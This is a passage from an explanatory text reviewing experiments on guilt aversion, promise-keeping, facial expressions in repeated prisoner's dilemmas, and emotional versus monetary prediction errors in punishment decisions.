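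*Measuring the willingness to pay to avoid guilt* (Bellemare, Sebald and Strobel, 2010) gives a clearer idea of the size of the false consensus problem. It estimated that responders in a representative Dutch sample would pay between €0.40 and €0.80 to avoid letting a proposer down by €1. Using people's stated beliefs without allowing for the correlation between beliefs and preferences doubled the estimate. If this range carried over to the Santa Barbara game, a player at the €0.80 end would repay when she thought her partner put the chance of repayment above 50%, and a player at the €0.40 end would never strictly prefer to repay.

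### Do people keep their word for its own sake?

A promise may matter even if it doesn't change what anyone expects, because people dislike breaking their word. Charness and Dufwenberg considered whether a fixed dislike of lying was the reason for repayment and rejected the idea, because it can't explain why 44% of second players repaid when they had no chance to write anything, or why repayment went with higher guesses. They add that poker players don't feel guilty about bluffing, since nobody at the table expects the truth.

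In a follow-up, *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let second players send only a ready-made promise or nothing. Players behaved much as they did without messages. If people kept promises only because they hated lying, a ready-made promise should bind them about as well as one in their own words. Guilt aversion explains the result better, provided that a ready-made promise does little to raise the other player's hopes. *Broken Promises* also reports some evidence that people dislike lying in itself.

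Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated promises from expectations by switching partners. In Jena, 192 students chatted in pairs, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. One student in each pair was then randomly chosen as the dictator and faced the same choice as the second player in Santa Barbara. Half the dictators got a new recipient who had chatted with somebody else. Dictators knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier chat, while recipients never found out. Recipients who had been promised a roll therefore had the same expectations whether or not they had been switched, so guilt aversion predicts that dictators will treat them alike.

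Dictators rolled 69% of the time for the person they had chatted with and 54% of the time for someone new, although their beliefs about what recipients expected differed little. The gap appeared in all six sessions. The comparison is sharper among dictators who had made a promise. A later experiment with 226 students in Rome makes the result more puzzling. It used partner switching in Charness and Dufwenberg's original game, where only the second player writes.

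| Whom the promisor faced | Rolled, Jena | Rolled, Rome |
|---|---|---|
| The person who had received her promise | 73% | 74% |
| Someone who had received another player's promise | 54% | 70% |
| Someone who had received no promise | 52% | 59% |

In Jena, dictators' choices depended on whether they had made the promise themselves. Dictators knew that a new recipient who had received a promise from someone else expected more than one who hadn't, but they treated the two almost the same. In Rome, players kept other people's promises almost as often as their own, and they repaid significantly less when the new partner had received no promise. Promises shifted expectations by about the same amount in both cities.

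The two experiments may have studied different things. Vanberg's students exchanged messages before either knew who would have the power to decide, so they could agree that each would roll if the other did. A one-way promise involves no such deal, and people may keep it mainly because of the hopes it raises. This explanation is plausible, but the Rome researchers proposed it after seeing their results, and the two samples also differ in country and date.

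Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Guilt aversion and moral commitment*, kept Vanberg's game but told players that the chance of a switch was either 25% or 75%. Recipients expect less from a promise when the person who made it will probably be replaced, so this changes expectations without changing what anyone wrote. Among switched dictators who had made a promise and whose new recipient had received one, men rolled 50% of the time when expectations were high and 27% when they were low. Women rolled 33% and 35% of the time. Women kept their own promises more often than other people's at both levels of expectation, whereas men did so only when expectations were low.

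The result for men is good evidence that expectations can matter on their own. The evidence for a difference between the sexes is weaker, with a *p*-value of 0.084 and about 45 decisions behind each high-expectation figure. Changing the chance of a switch also moved men's beliefs by 14 points and women's by 7, though this gap wasn't significant. If that gap is real, men may have responded more because their beliefs changed more.

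### Expectations that the promisor raised herself

Experiments that show a player her partner's guess, or pair her with a stranger who received somebody else's promise, may miss the case in which guilt is strongest. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, argue that people feel bound by hopes they raised themselves. They had 280 students in Los Angeles play trust games in which the second player might be unable to repay. After the first player went in, a "reliable" device left the second player able to repay with a probability of 5/6, or an "unreliable" one with a probability of 1/6. Both players knew which device was in use. If she was able to repay, only she learned this, and she could then give him $12, $9, $6, $3 or nothing.

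The device changes the first player's expectations but not the second player's promise or options. A first player who trusts the promise completely expects $10 with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. Second players who had promised gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a highly significant difference. Among those who sent other messages or none, the difference was smaller and not significant. Ederer and Stremitzer call this conditional guilt aversion, meaning that other people's expectations matter only if one's own promise supports them.

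They acknowledge that players chose whether to promise, so people who promise may simply be the ones who care about expectations. The effect is also small, since raising the first player's highest possible expectation from $2 to $10 added only 60 cents to what promisors gave. With the unreliable device, the first player expects at most $2, so a player whose only motive is to avoid falling short of that has no reason to give more than $3, the smallest gift on offer. Promisors gave more than twice that. Expectations seem to influence people who have promised, but most of what they gave must have come from something else, such as fairness or a wish to keep their word.

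### Guilt against inequality

*Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2026) compares guilt aversion directly with inequity aversion. In the original game, the second player can share, which doubles both players' starting money, or take, which gives the second player somewhat more than that and the first player nothing. Stringhi doubled the first player's payoffs and left the second player's unchanged. With this change, taking disappoints the first player more, so guilt aversion predicts more sharing. But sharing gives the second player half as much as the first, so inequity aversion predicts less.

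Sharing fell from 44% to 20%, and the proportion of first players who trusted fell from 34% to 14%. Stringhi concludes that people repay trust mainly because they prefer equality. That does seem to have been the stronger motive here. It is less clear how strongly guilt aversion predicted the opposite, because second players also thought their partners expected a 20% chance of sharing instead of 35%. Twice the money at a 20% chance is worth only about a seventh more than the original sum at 35%. On those beliefs, the guilt from taking would have risen only slightly, and a large new inequality could easily outweigh that. Repaying also made the second player the poorer of the two, so the result may not carry over to a situation where repaying makes them equal.

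An experiment published in 2025 found more support for guilt aversion. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure how each second player's preferred split depended on what the partner expected, and in one version they showed the answers to both players. Guilt aversion was the most common pattern, and showing the answers shifted beliefs and behaviour in the direction the theory predicts. However, the questionnaire draws attention to expectations, so it may make people care about them more than they would in an ordinary game.

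### The feeling that follows a wrong

Psychologists use "guilt" more broadly, for a feeling that can follow any harm a person has caused. This includes disappointing someone, but also hurting them by accident or taking more than one's share.

In 2003 the psychologists Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au induced guilt in some players between two stretches of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players who had been uncooperative in the first stretch cooperated more in the second if they had been made to feel guilty. In a second study, the researchers asked people who had made selfish offers in an ultimatum game how they felt about it. Most of those who felt guilty made generous offers a week later, while most of those who felt no guilt did not.

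Ilona de Hooge, Marcel Zeelenberg and Seger Breugelmans reported a similar pattern in 2007. In a dilemma game, guilt made people cooperate more if they normally put their own payoffs first, while people already inclined to share had less room to change. Shame had no such effect. *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people in an international experiment were more generous when they knew how their actions would hurt others, and that the effect appeared to come more from guilt than from concern about being judged.

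Inducing guilt in players is a better test than asking them to report it, because induced guilt can't be a by-product of a concern for fairness. The prisoner's dilemma result is especially hard for the formula to explain. Writing about a past misdeed doesn't change what the partner expects, so τ stays the same and the formula predicts no change in behaviour.

In a 2011 study, De Hooge and colleagues had guilty people divide money between themselves, the person they had wronged and a third person. They gave the victim more than other participants did, but they took the extra from the third person and kept about as much for themselves as the others did. We would expect this if guilt is an urge to repair a particular wrong. A player with the economists' utility function would also worry about letting down the third person, and would have no special reason to protect her own share.

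### Guilt in the scanner

Luke Chang, Alec Smith, Dufwenberg and Alan Sanfey tried to connect the formula with the feeling in a 2011 brain imaging study. They scanned second players in a trust game and asked them how much they thought the first players expected to get back. The second players mostly returned close to the amount they believed was expected. When they matched that amount, they showed more activity in several regions, including the insula and the supplementary motor area. When they returned less, they showed more activity in regions associated with reward, such as the nucleus accumbens.

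After the game, players rated how guilty they would have felt if they had returned less. Those who said they would have felt guiltier also showed a larger difference in activity in the insula and the supplementary motor area. This is the best part of the study because it links choices, brain activity and feeling in the same people.

These results don't show that guilt caused the repayments. Insula activity can't identify guilt any better than it identified anger in ultimatum responders. The players reported their own beliefs about what others expected, and the false consensus effect could have led generous players to report high expectations, as it could have in the Santa Barbara experiment. The guilt was also hypothetical, because a player who returns what she thinks her partner expected has done nothing to feel guilty about.

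### Whether the parameter measures the feeling

That last point is a general difference between γ and guilt as psychologists study it. In the formula, players repay because they foresee guilt, so the most guilt-prone players repay and never feel it. Ketelaar and Au's players felt guilty and then changed their behavior. Both effects could still come from a single disposition, since people who suffer badly from guilt have the most reason to avoid it.

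Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens (2019), in *Guilt aversion in economics and psychology*, found some support for this. They measured people's sensitivity to guilt, γ, with economists' methods in trust and dictator games, and also with a psychologists' questionnaire on proneness to guilt. The two measures correlated significantly in both games. The correlation would be unlikely if γ had nothing to do with guilt, but generous people might score high on both measures for reasons that have little to do with guilt.

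Vanberg thinks people may keep promises to avoid guilt on either account, and that the open question is what triggers the guilt. In the formula, the trigger is an outcome worse than the other person expected, whereas Vanberg thinks it is breaking an obligation. An experiment could separate the two by having second players promise to repay, then letting both players see that most people in the second player's position break such promises. The second player would then know that her partner expects almost nothing, so the formula would put her guilt close to zero. If she still repaid, and said that keeping the money would make her feel very guilty, γτ would be a poor measure of the feeling that moved her.

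The opposite result would be equally informative. If learning of a partner's high hopes made second players repay more but left their guilt unchanged, the formula would predict their choices well but be wrong about the emotion. Neither Vanberg nor Ellingsen and colleagues asked players how guilty they felt, so their experiments can't show which result is closer to the truth.

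## Cooperating with a partner who shows emotion in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can look at their partner's face after every round for clues about what the partner will do next. Someone whose partner smiles when both have cooperated may cooperate again because she expects the partner to do the same, or because the smile pleases her. To judge how much seeing a face adds to cooperation, it helps to know how much selfish players should cooperate without seeing one.

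### Repeated games with no fixed end

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier (5 points each for mutual cooperation, 3 each for mutual defection, and 7 and 2 when one player exploits the other), selfish players can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round, *d*, is at least 0.5. This threshold assumes each player is sure the other will cooperate until someone defects, so it doesn't account for the risk of meeting a partner who always defects.

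A stricter test, called risk dominance, assumes the partner is equally likely to be either kind of player. The table shows what a player earns on average over the whole game.

| | Partner cooperates until someone defects | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until someone defects** | 5/(1 − *d*) | 2 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*) |
| **Always defect** | 7 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*) | 3/(1 − *d*) |

Adding up each row, cooperating is at least as good when 2/(1 − *d*) is 5 or more, so *d* must be at least 0.6. Above that, cooperating can be the better choice even if the partner probably isn't the cooperative kind. A 20% chance that they are is enough if *d* is 0.75, and about 6% is enough if *d* is 0.9.

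Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, checked both thresholds against data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. Participants played the whole repeated game several times with different partners. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round of their first, seventh and fifteenth games.

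| | Game 1 | Game 7 | Game 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the basic threshold | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Above the basic threshold | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Below the risk-dominance threshold | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Above the risk-dominance threshold | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The thresholds predict the direction well, especially once people have some experience, but they are much worse at predicting how many people will cooperate. Cooperation was risk dominant in all three combinations with a continuation probability of 0.875. In the seventh game, 86% of participants cooperated in one of them, but only 30% and 35% did in the other two. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that people often fail to cooperate even when cooperation is both stable and the less risky choice.

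### Games with a known last round

If everyone knows which round is the last, selfish players who reason backwards from it defect in every round. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that this argument can fail if a player has a little doubt about her partner. Suppose a woman plays against a selfish man, but thinks there is a probability *q* that he can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying her previous move.

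If a selfish player makes a move that a tit-for-tat player wouldn't make, his partner learns that he is selfish, and both defect from then on. Defecting therefore earns him at most one good round. By imitating tit-for-tat, he keeps her unsure whether he is selfish, and she gains from cooperating with someone who may copy her moves. Near the end, too few rounds remain to make the imitation worthwhile, and cooperation breaks down.

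Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the game's length. With the payoffs above, their proof guarantees that he imitates tit-for-tat while more than 2 + 6/*q* rounds remain. In a 20-round game, the guarantee covers the first round only if *q* is above a third. They note that their limits are loose, so a smaller doubt may be enough. Cooperation can even survive if she knows that he is selfish, provided he isn't sure that she knows.

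In another version of the model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then one of the possible equilibria. This version matters for the experiments below because a person who enjoys mutual cooperation is likely to smile when it happens, so even a selfish player has a reason to watch for a smile.

Experiments give the reputation model some support. Andreoni and Miller tested it directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel report in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) that the details of the game affect how much people cooperate at first, which should not happen if everyone reasons backwards from the end.

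The doubt also seems reasonable, since conditional cooperators are common. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, had people play eight versions of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Depending on the payoffs, between 27% and 48% chose to cooperate if and only if the first mover did. But more than 70% changed their strategy at least once between versions, so most people are less rigid than the tit-for-tat player in the model.

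### Twenty rounds with a scripted partner

De Melo and Terada recruited 321 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play 20 rounds with the payoffs above. The participants knew the number of rounds. Each played with a computer program that had an animated face, but thought the partner was another participant. The program was either extortionate or generous, and its expressions were either cooperative or competitive. Each participant faced one of the four combinations.

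| Outcome of the last round | Extortionate partner cooperates next | Generous partner cooperates next | Cooperative expression | Competitive expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 69.2% | 100% | joy | regret |
| Only the participant cooperated | 53.8% | 100% | regret | joy |
| Only the partner cooperated | 0% | 18.2% | anger | anger |
| Both defected | 0% | 36.4% | neutral | neutral |

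The generous partner cooperated in the first round and the extortionate one defected. De Melo and Terada described the game to participants as a choice between two investment projects and never used the words "cooperate" or "defect".

A participant who knew either program and cared only about points would cooperate for 19 rounds and defect in the twentieth. Given the probabilities in the table, defecting makes the partner so much less likely to cooperate in the next round that the loss outweighs the immediate gain. Steady cooperation earns 5 points a round against the generous partner, but only about 3.9 on average against the extortionate partner, who gets 5.7. Constant defection against the extortionate partner would leave both players with 3.

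By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a participant whose dislike of being behind, alpha, is above 0.5 would rather have 3 points each than 3.9 for herself and 5.7 for her partner. She might therefore refuse to cooperate with an extortionist even if she understood the program perfectly. A selfish participant might defect because she hadn't worked out that cooperating would earn her more points.

Participants cooperated about 31 percentage points more often with the generous partner than with the extortionate one. The partner's expressions had a smaller effect, with participants cooperating about 10 points more often when the expressions were cooperative. Cooperation began high, settled at a lower level and dropped again in the last round, as one would expect if some people were cooperating to protect future rounds.

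De Melo and Terada conclude that expressions mattered with the generous partner but not with the extortionist. The evidence for that difference is weak. The effect of expressions was significant only with the generous partner, but the standard test of whether the two effects differed was not significant (*p* = 0.068). De Melo and Terada also found that cooperation was higher with a generous, cooperative-looking partner than in the other three conditions, and this difference was highly significant. But the large effect of generosity could produce that result even if expressions worked equally well with both partners.

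*Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2021) used the same two programs in a larger experiment with 711 participants. The experiment added a partner whose face stayed neutral and gave each partner a good, bad or unknown reputation at the start. Participants cooperated more with partners who showed cooperative expressions than with those who showed neutral or competitive ones. This suggests that cooperative expressions raise cooperation, but gives less reason to think that competitive ones lower it.

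In the 2020 experiment, de Melo and Terada also studied how faces might affect choices. In each round, participants saw the outcome, reported how they felt about it, saw the partner's expression and then said how likely the partner was to cooperate next time. De Melo and Terada used these answers to separate the effects on cooperation. Of the 31 points due to generosity, they attributed 20.5 to higher expectations and 11.7 to joy, with no significant effect left over. Of the 10 points due to expressions, they attributed 5.5 to expectations and reported no significant contribution from joy.

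This seems to favour the view that people use expressions to predict behaviour, but nobody assigned expectations or joy at random. A participant who cooperates with the generous partner gets cooperation back, which raises both her expectations and her joy. Her choices therefore partly cause the reported expectations and joy that are supposed to explain them.

### Five arrows between faces, feelings and choices

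Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion*, drew a five-arrow diagram of the ways emotion can enter a game like this one.

| Arrow | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| A | the player's own feelings | the player's choices |
| B | the partner's expressions | the player's choices |
| C | the partner's expressions | the player's feelings |
| D | the partner's actions | the player's feelings |
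| E | events outside the game | the player's feelings |

Most of the emotional explanations in earlier sections, such as anger at a low offer, follow arrow D and then arrow A. Experiments that provoke anger with a memory from outside the game follow arrow E and then arrow A. Arrow B covers a player who uses her partner's face to predict what the partner will do, without feeling anything herself.

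The diagram leaves out the most obvious connection, the direct one from the partner's actions to the player's choices. A selfish player who copies her partner's last move is responding directly to those actions, and so is a player who returns kindness out of an unemotional preference for doing so. Without a sixth arrow for this connection, a reader could easily attribute ordinary reciprocity to emotion.

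The researchers later analysed 6,380 individual rounds from 319 participants in the 2020 experiment. The partner's expressions had the clearest influence on participants' feelings. Participants whose partner smiled after mutual cooperation reported more joy when both cooperated. Those whose partner smiled after exploiting them reported relatively more joy when they themselves exploited the partner. Both patterns held whether the partner was generous or extortionate.

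The original analysis found that generosity had a large effect on joy and expressions almost none. This is compatible with the reanalysis, though the two seem contradictory, because they measured different things. Generous partners produced more joy overall because they produced more rounds that anybody would enjoy. The reanalysis measured which outcomes people enjoyed once they had happened, and there the partner's expression mattered more.

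The outcome of the last round predicted a player's next move better than her reported feeling or type of partner did. People cooperated most after mutual cooperation and least after mutual defection, whether or not they reported joy. Reported feeling made a difference mainly after mutual cooperation, when people who reported joy were more likely to cooperate again. In those rounds the partner's expressions also affected the next choice, but the partner's strategy did not.

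Arrow C looks fairly strong in these data and arrow A looks weak, but both results call for caution. Players partly choose their own outcomes, so those who reach mutual cooperation with a competitive-looking partner may differ from those who reach it with a friendly one. The analysis also treats each person's twenty rounds as separate evidence, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Participants may not have felt the emotions they reported, either. They knew that the partner would see their answers, so clicking on "joy" was also a way of sending a message. The researchers suggest that a partner who openly enjoys exploiting people may make it seem acceptable to admit to the same pleasure. If so, the face changed what people were willing to report, and arrow C could be weaker than it looks.

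### Reading a partner's goals from a face

The inference behind arrow B is called reverse appraisal. If an emotion comes from judging an event against one's goals, an observer who sees both the event and the emotion can infer the goals. A player who smiles after mutual cooperation probably wanted it, while one who looks regretful probably wanted to exploit the other player and missed the chance. A smile after exploiting someone suggests the opposite goal, so the observer needs to know what the smile is about. In experiments published in 2014, de Melo and others showed that people draw such conclusions from expressions.

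Terada, de Melo and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* (2025), turned this idea into a mathematical model. It describes the partner's goals by an angle θ, called social value orientation, which sets how much weight the partner gives to each player's points:

*U* = cos θ · (own points) + sin θ · (other's points)

At 0° the partner cares only about their own points, and at 45° they care equally about both players' points. The model turns the utility of each of the four possible outcomes into a share between 0 and 1:

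*V*(outcome) = exp(κ*U*(outcome)) / sum of exp(κ*U*) over all four outcomes

Here κ measures how sensitive the partner is to differences in utility. The probability that the partner cooperates is the sum of the *V*s for the two outcomes in which they cooperate. The probability of joy after mutual cooperation, or after exploiting someone, is the *V* of that outcome divided by the largest *V*. The probability of regret is one minus the probability of joy.

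Take the payoffs above, with κ set to 1 for illustration, and consider only two kinds of partner.

| Probability that the partner | Selfish partner (0°) | Prosocial partner (45°) |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 12% | 73% |
| shows joy after mutual cooperation | 14% | 100% |
| shows joy after exploiting the participant | 100% | 49% |

An observer who starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, and then sees the partner cooperate, should put the chance of a prosocial partner at 86%. If the partner also smiles after mutual cooperation, the figure rises to 98%. If the partner defects against her, it falls to 24%, and a smile brings it down to 13%. A look of regret after exploiting her would rule out the selfish partner altogether, since in the model a purely selfish person never regrets getting 7 points. (The full model allows every angle in between, so one face doesn't produce certainty.)

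In this calculation, the observer treats her partner's face as evidence, much as she would treat a record of the partner's past behaviour, and she need not feel anything herself. This makes the model a natural addition to the rational choice account. But the model explains only what she believes. To cooperate, she also needs a reason to return cooperation, such as a dislike of earning more than her partner or the prospect of gains from future rounds.

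Terada and colleagues tested the model on the 711 participants from the 2021 experiment. They gave it the partner's initial reputation as a starting belief and updated that belief after every round. The angles it inferred correlated at 0.36 with participants' final ratings of the partner's reputation. Its predictions correlated at 0.42 with how likely participants thought the partner was to cooperate in the last round.

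These correlations are moderate. Squaring them shows that the model accounts for about 13% of the variation in ratings and 18% of the variation in expectations. They also don't measure how much the faces contributed. Participants rated generous partners better and the model gave those partners higher estimates, so a version of the model that ignored expressions might do nearly as well. Terada and colleagues don't report that comparison. In the 2021 experiment, the partner's strategy explained roughly ten times as much of the variation in final reputation as the partner's expressions did.

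Expressions did have some effect on reputation in the experiment. De Melo and colleagues report that a generous partner who began with a bad reputation recovered a good one only by also showing cooperative emotions, and that an extortionist with a good reputation had to show them to keep it. The Bayesian model can explain both findings, since an observer who sees mixed evidence should give more weight to evidence that resolves the ambiguity.

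Terada and colleagues acknowledge that they derived the probabilities of joy and regret from theory and didn't check them against real expressions. In the model, a perfectly prosocial person always smiles after mutual cooperation, but real people surely smile less consistently. Every observer in the model also has the same habits, though some people may pay little attention to faces.

### Does the observer have to feel anything?

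The rival explanation combines arrows C and A. The partner's smile pleases the observer, and she cooperates because she is pleased. The psychologist Gerben van Kleef's theory of emotions as social information allows for both this emotional reaction and inferences about the partner's goals from facial expressions, so the question is how much each contributes.

If people use a partner's expressions only to infer intentions, the expressions should stop mattering once those intentions are clear, whereas an emotion-based account predicts that they can still affect cooperation. De Melo and Terada say expressions had no effect with the extortionist because that partner's intentions were already clear. But participants also rated the extortionist's emotions as less genuine than the generous partner's (3.98 versus 4.94 out of 7). People are unlikely to be moved by a smile they think is fake, so an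 emotion-based account also predicts no effect here.

In *Post-play communication of emotions facilitates prosociality and cooperation*, Gately and Alsharawy (2024) recruited 196 people online to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with real partners. Players reported their feelings only after seeing the outcome, by choosing from a row of cartoon figures, so faces couldn't inform the decision to cooperate or defect. In one condition, both players knew in advance that they would see each other's answers, while in the other the answers stayed private.

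Each participant played under two conditions, one in which their partner's feelings were private and one in which they would or might see them. Among the 98 who were certain to see their partner's feelings, 66.3% cooperated, compared with 55.1% of the same people when feelings were private (*p* = 0.035). Of the 23 who changed their choice between conditions, 17 cooperated only when they would see the partner's feelings. The other 98 participants had only a chance of seeing them, and their cooperation rose from 55.1% to 59.2%, which was not significant. The difference between the two groups wasn't significant either, so it is hard to say whether certainty matters.

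Reverse appraisal can't explain this increase, because players made their choices before they saw any feelings. People may have cooperated to avoid learning that they had upset someone, and such anticipated guilt also fits a rational choice account. Players also knew that the partner would see their feelings, and some may have wanted to avoid looking pleased with a selfish result. They took part in both conditions, which could also have made the purpose of the study obvious.

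Oudah and Wooders (2026), in *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas*, studied real expressions in a repeated game. Pairs of students in Abu Dhabi played at least 30 rounds, after which each round had a 10% chance of being the last. Software read each player's face through a webcam. It showed 86 of the 172 students their partner's strongest emotion on a simple cartoon face, if the emotion was intense enough. The other 86 saw no face.

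Students who saw the cartoon faces cooperated more. The fitted model implies that a typical student would cooperate about 76% of the time with the faces and 67% without them. The faces made no significant difference after a round in which a player or their partner had cooperated, but after a defection, students who could see them were more likely to cooperate again. Oudah and Wooders think a sad face makes a defection look less hostile and so easier to forgive.

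Their explanation is plausible, but the cartoons had no expression for regret or guilt, which would be the clearest sign of remorse. Past moves were still the strongest predictor of what people did. The researchers also ran the two conditions about five months apart. Their regression groups the choices under 86 player numbers, although 172 people took part, and doesn't account for partners influencing each other. The result is therefore probably less certain than its *p*-value of under 0.001 suggests.

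The payoffs in Abu Dhabi were 60 for mutual cooperation, 20 for mutual defection, 80 for exploiting the partner and 0 for being exploited. These give a basic threshold of one third and a risk-dominance threshold of one half. Even selfish players therefore had a good reason to cooperate again after a defection, if they could convince each other that they meant to. Facial expressions could have helped them do that without changing how anyone felt.

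The effect is harder to find when people see ordinary faces. In *Facial Regulation During Dyadic Interaction* (Shore, Robertson and colleagues, 2023), 50 pairs played ten rounds over a silent video link while software coded their expressions. A partner's defection multiplied the odds that a player would defect next by 2.6. After the researchers controlled for this, none of the coded expressions, including smiles, predicted the next move.

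Players were slightly more likely to cooperate if they thought their partner had exaggerated a positive expression, or had held it back less. The researchers had expected the opposite, since earlier studies had found that people distrust expressions that seem forced. Players rated their partner's expressions after the game, while watching clips of it, so their memory of what happened next may have influenced the ratings.

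Players cooperated in about 75% of the rounds in this study, and 16 pairs cooperated in all ten, so there was little variation for facial expressions to explain. How easy the faces were to read may also matter. De Melo and Terada's program showed a clear expression according to a fixed rule, and the Abu Dhabi software reduced each face to one strong emotion. Real faces are more ambiguous, so players can infer less from them. If that is why expressions explained little here, experiments with scripted faces probably overestimate how much expressions matter in everyday dealings.

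### The cost of inventing a partner

De Melo and Terada used a program because they wanted to separate the effect of a face from the effect of an action. They needed partners who were generous and yet smiled after exploiting someone, and few real people would do that consistently for 20 rounds. This meant lying to the participants. The 2021 experiment also used programs and invented the partners' reputations. The two experiments misled more than 1,000 people in total, and the researchers told them the truth afterwards.

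Experimental economists generally refuse to deceive participants, because people who find out may stop believing what experimenters tell them. The risk is greater on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the same people take part in many studies. De Melo and Terada accepted only workers with a good record on earlier tasks, and these workers had probably met other invented partners.

Suspicion that the partner is a program could also distort the results. A participant who suspects this has less reason to act on concern for other people's payoffs, since nobody else may gain or lose from her choice, and less reason to treat a smile as evidence about anyone's goals. The low ratings for the extortionist's emotions may partly reflect such suspicion, if participants found its behaviour mechanical. In that case, its expressions might have failed to influence them because they doubted that the partner was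 human, and a real extortionist's smile could still influence people.

Angelika-Nikita and colleagues defend machines' use of emotional expressions. They point out that people also use expressions strategically, and that showing regret can help repair a relationship even if the person feels none. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that a machine's smile is always a lie. But it doesn't justify telling someone that a machine is a person, and the participants who played against an extortionist that expressed regret did not benefit from the expressions.

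Experiments with real partners avoid the deception, but the experimenter loses control over who smiles and when. They could keep most of that control by telling participants that a program is playing on behalf of a real person, who will receive its points, and that the program also chooses the expressions. Participants would then know that the faces don't show anyone's feelings. If a smile after mutual cooperation still made them cooperate more, the effect would be hard to explain as an inference about the partner's emotions, and the case that the smile directly affects participants' own feelings would be much stronger.

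## Predicting punishment from surprise in money and surprise in feeling

A player who expects cooperation and meets defection earns less than she expected, and probably feels worse than she expected too. In 2021 the psychologists Joseph Heffner, Jae-Young Son and Oriel FeldmanHall measured these two surprises separately to see which better predicts whether people punish. They had people rate their feelings before choosing whether to punish, which avoids a weakness of many experiments on anger, where people rate their feelings only afterwards.

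### Two kinds of prediction error

A prediction error is the difference between what happens and what a person expected. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a family of models in which people and animals adjust their expectations whenever a reward is larger or smaller than expected. The reward error is the money received minus the money expected, which is close to what the formal theory of anger calls frustration. The emotion error is the feeling reported minus the feeling expected. Participants report feelings by clicking on a square grid whose horizontal axis measures valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and whose vertical axis measures arousal, or how worked up they feel.

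Suppose a responder in a $10 ultimatum game expects an offer of $4.50 and is offered $2. Her reward error is −2.50. Before the offer she forecast a pleasantness of 60, on a scale from −250 to 250, and after it she reports −90, so her valence error is −150. If she forecast an arousal of 10 and reports 70, her arousal error is 60. Another responder with the same expectation and offer has the same reward error, but if she forecast a pleasantness of 20 and reports −10, her valence error is only −30.

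*How do emotions and reward guide social decisions?*, the researchers' summary of their work, illustrates the difference between surprise in money and surprise in feeling with a salary negotiation. An applicant who has already lowered her salary expectations may still be dismayed if her prospective boss turns combative.

Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall put all three errors into one regression that estimates the odds of punishing. They first divided each error by its typical size so that the effects could be compared, with zero still meaning that the forecast was exactly right. In their first experiment, the estimate was

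log-odds of punishing = −2.56 − 1.10 · (reward error) − 1.92 · (valence error) + 0.53 · (arousal error)

For a typical participant, the formula gives these probabilities.

| Errors, in units of typical size | Chance of punishing |
|---|---|
| none | 7% |
| money one unit below forecast | 19% |
| pleasantness one unit below forecast | 35% |
| money and pleasantness both one unit below | 61% |
| the same, with arousal one unit above forecast | 73% |

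A one-unit shortfall in money multiplies the odds of punishing by 3, and a one-unit shortfall in pleasantness multiplies them by almost 7.

### Which error predicts punishment better?

The research covered four experiments with 1,016 participants. In the first, 364 people recruited online played 20 one-dollar ultimatum games, with offers between 5 and 50 cents. Some decided on behalf of another responder. Valence errors predicted rejection significantly better than reward errors did. The result was the same in the second experiment, with 228 people. That experiment also included rounds without questions about feelings, and there was no sign that the questions had weakened the influence of money.

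In the fourth experiment, 351 people filled in a depression questionnaire after playing. The 205 who scored below the threshold for being at risk of depression relied more on valence errors than on reward errors (−2.08 against −1.41). The 146 at risk relied more on reward errors than on valence errors (−1.43 against −0.94), and arousal errors had no effect in this group. Reward errors mattered about equally in both groups. The people at risk also punished very unfair offers less.

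The researchers conclude that depression weakens the use of emotion but not of money, so the two are separable. They thought it unlikely that people at risk simply had less reliable emotion errors, because the errors had nearly the same spread in both groups. But a noisier measurement can have the same spread as an accurate one and still predict choices less well. People at risk also placed emotion words closer to the neutral point of the grid, so they may have used the grid differently.

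The evidence that both errors matter is stronger than the evidence about which matters more. Reward and valence errors were closely correlated within each person (0.80), but the test comparing their effects treated the two estimates as independent, which probably makes the difference look more certain than it is. The reported *p*-values are also one-tailed. If they were doubled, the results of the first two experiments would still be significant, but the *p*-value for the comparison among people not at risk of depression would rise from 0.036 to about 0.07.

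A more basic problem is that the ranking reversed when the researchers ignored expectations. The offer then predicted rejection better than the feeling people reported on seeing it. If a responder rejects anything below 30 cents whatever she expected, the reward error predicts her choices less well than the offer does, because it mixes the offer with an expectation she doesn't care about. Her reported feeling can then pick up the part of the offer's influence that the reward error misses. The researchers checked this by adding people's forecasts to the regression, and valence errors still helped to predict punishment. This is decent evidence that feelings add something, but it doesn't establish that they matter more than money.

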